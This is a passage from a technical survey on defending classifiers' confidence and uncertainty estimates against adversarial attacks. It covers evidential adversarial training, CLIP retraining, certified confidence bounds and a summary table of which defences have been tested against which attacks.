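Galil and El-Yaniv suggested training on ACE, and Obadinma and colleagues propose a similar defence. According to Ledda and colleagues, this defence replaces the usual adversarial examples with ones from the maximum miscalibration attack, which has the same aim as ACE. The network therefore trains on perturbations that need not change any label and that ordinary adversarial training may overlook.

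Obadinma and colleagues also propose *compression scaling* to counteract under-confidence attacks. This correction, applied after training, spreads low confidence scores over a higher range, so it will also raise scores that are low for good reason. If it keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot repair the ranking that ACE disrupts.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues tested how well models trained with six existing methods rank their answers under attack. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks on the predicted label, and ranked answers by predictive entropy. Their main measure is AUGRC, Traub and colleagues' alternative to AURC. AUGRC divides the number of errors by the total number of inputs.

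AUGRC depends on both accuracy and how well uncertainty ranks the answers. If every wrong answer is more uncertain than every right one, the curve stays at zero until only wrong answers remain to be added, then rises in a straight line to the error rate e. The area is e²/2, the lowest possible value for that error rate. Subtracting it from the reported AUGRC leaves the part due to bad ranking.

The next table does this for a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. AUGRC is multiplied by 100. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, and IKL-AT uses a refined version of the KL divergence. With *weight perturbation*, training perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

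| Training | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Lowest possible AUGRC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| PGD with weight perturbation | 53.6% | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 55.9% | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.4% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

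The differences support Sournac and colleagues' main finding that higher accuracy under attack does not reliably come with better ranking. IKL-AT has the highest accuracy under attack but ranks its answers much worse than plain PGD training does.

The last row is their own method. It trains an evidential network, whose outputs α(c) measure the evidence for each class. For each training image, PGD looks for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of these outputs. Training then minimises the evidential loss on the clean image plus a penalty on that change.

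Limiting the change in the logarithms is useful because it also limits the change in the total strength S and the predicted probabilities. If no ln α(c) changes by more than 0.1, S changes by at most 10.5%, and each predicted probability by a factor of at most 1.22. Training reduces the change only on the images used in training, so it does not guarantee protection against attacks.

The method raised accuracy from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52 compared with the best earlier method, averaged over clean and attacked images and four kinds of data augmentation. However, its gain over plain PGD training under attack comes from accuracy, since the ranking is no better.

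The ablations also cast doubt on the reason for the improvement. In tests with one kind of augmentation, removing weight perturbation raised AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of plain PGD training. Replacing the attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the label lowered AUGRC from 6.67 to 6.38, so aiming the training attack at uncertainty did not improve the ranking.

The main experiments also don't include attacks designed to change uncertainty. Going by the AUGRC figures for plain PGD training, a randomly chosen right answer was less uncertain than a randomly chosen wrong one 97.5% of the time under AutoAttack, but only 87% of the time on clean images. This surprising improvement probably arises because AutoAttack's standard software keeps the original image whenever it fails to change the label, so right answers keep the normal confidence that ACE would lower.

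### Retraining CLIP

To stop attacks from lowering CLIP's uncertainty, Lu and colleagues turn the similarity s between an image and each text description, which lies between −1 and 1, into a Dirichlet parameter:

α = exp((s + 1)/0.07)

They then retrain CLIP so that a perturbation changes the whole Dirichlet distribution as little as possible. Earlier methods mostly pulled the features of an attacked image towards the description of the right class, without accounting for the image's similarity to the other descriptions. An image of a wolf should stay closer to "dog" than to "lorry", and those relative similarities are part of the model's uncertainty.

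The constant 0.07 also makes the predictions less confident. If two descriptions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the probabilities are 67% and 33%. CLIP's usual constant of about 0.01 would give 99.3% and 0.7%.

In tests on 16 single-label data sets and one multi-label data set, the retrained model's uncertainty was better calibrated under attack, and its accuracy on clean images remained strong. The measure of epistemic uncertainty, C/(Σα + C) for C classes, is useful only for comparing images, because with ten classes even an image with zero similarity to every description gets a value below one in a million. The attacks that motivated the method target the label, so resistance to them does not show resistance to ACE.

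### Certified bounds

A *certified* bound holds for every perturbation within the budget, not just those that researchers tried. Randomised smoothing, which the section on conformal prediction used to bound scores, also bounds a classifier's confidence. If p is a label's average probability over many noisy copies of an input, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can only move it between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

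where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For p = 90% and σ = 0.5, the limits are:

| Length ε | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 99% |
| 1 | 24% | 99.9% |
| 1.74 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The last row corresponds to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual attack budget. The bound is useless for changes of that size. Arce and colleagues show that smoothing is a special case of their post-training defence, one that assumes the attacker only adds random noise.

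Even a tight bound on confidence gives no useful bound on calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right. An attacker who knows which answers are right lowers their confidence to 79% and raises that of the wrong ones to 81%. If a bin boundary lies at 80%, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.33. A system that answers only when confidence is above 80% would then give only wrong answers.

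The Brier score does not have this problem, since it rises only from 0.160 to 0.167. In general, if no confidence can change by more than Δ, the average Brier score changes by at most 2Δ. An engineer who wants to certify the quality of probabilities should therefore certify the Brier score. An attacker who does not know which answers are right is also much less dangerous, because if the model was calibrated and the changes are unrelated to correctness, the calibration error stays within Δ.

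For Gaussian processes, the 2021 guarantees mentioned earlier limit how far an attacker can move the mean of a regression. A bound on the standard deviation s(x) of the function's value follows from the triangle inequality. The standard deviation at x′ is at most the one at x plus that of the difference between the two values, and data can only reduce the latter. With a prior variance of 1 and a prior correlation ρ between the two values,

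|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ √(2 − 2ρ)

For the common squared-exponential kernel, the right-hand side is about ε/ℓ, where ℓ is the distance over which the function typically varies. If ℓ is ten times the attack budget ε, no attack can change the standard deviation by more than 0.1. This limit holds for any training data, as long as the kernel stays fixed and the posterior is exact. A neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer doesn't have this protection unless engineers also limit how fast its features change.

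### Which defences have faced which attacks

A dash in the table means that the main experiments above did not test that combination. The table omits two defences from earlier sections because they solve other problems. Robust conformal prediction protects prediction sets, and Confidential Guardian checks for dishonest owners.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Training on random or learned attacks | Evidential adversarial training | Retrained CLIP | Certified confidence |
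|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the label | Ranking varies by method | Lower log loss | Ranks about as well as plain PGD training | Better calibrated | Limits the change |
| Lowers entropy on familiar inputs | Partial protection | – | – | – | Limits the change |
| Raises entropy | Partial protection | Large gain on wine, none on digits | – | – | Limits the change |
| Reorders right and wrong answers (ACE) | Helps only at small budgets | – | – | – | Cannot protect close rankings |
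| Makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar | Partial, but one of six networks failed | Higher accuracy after rejection | – | – | Limits the change |
| Poisons the training data | – | – | – | – | No guarantee |
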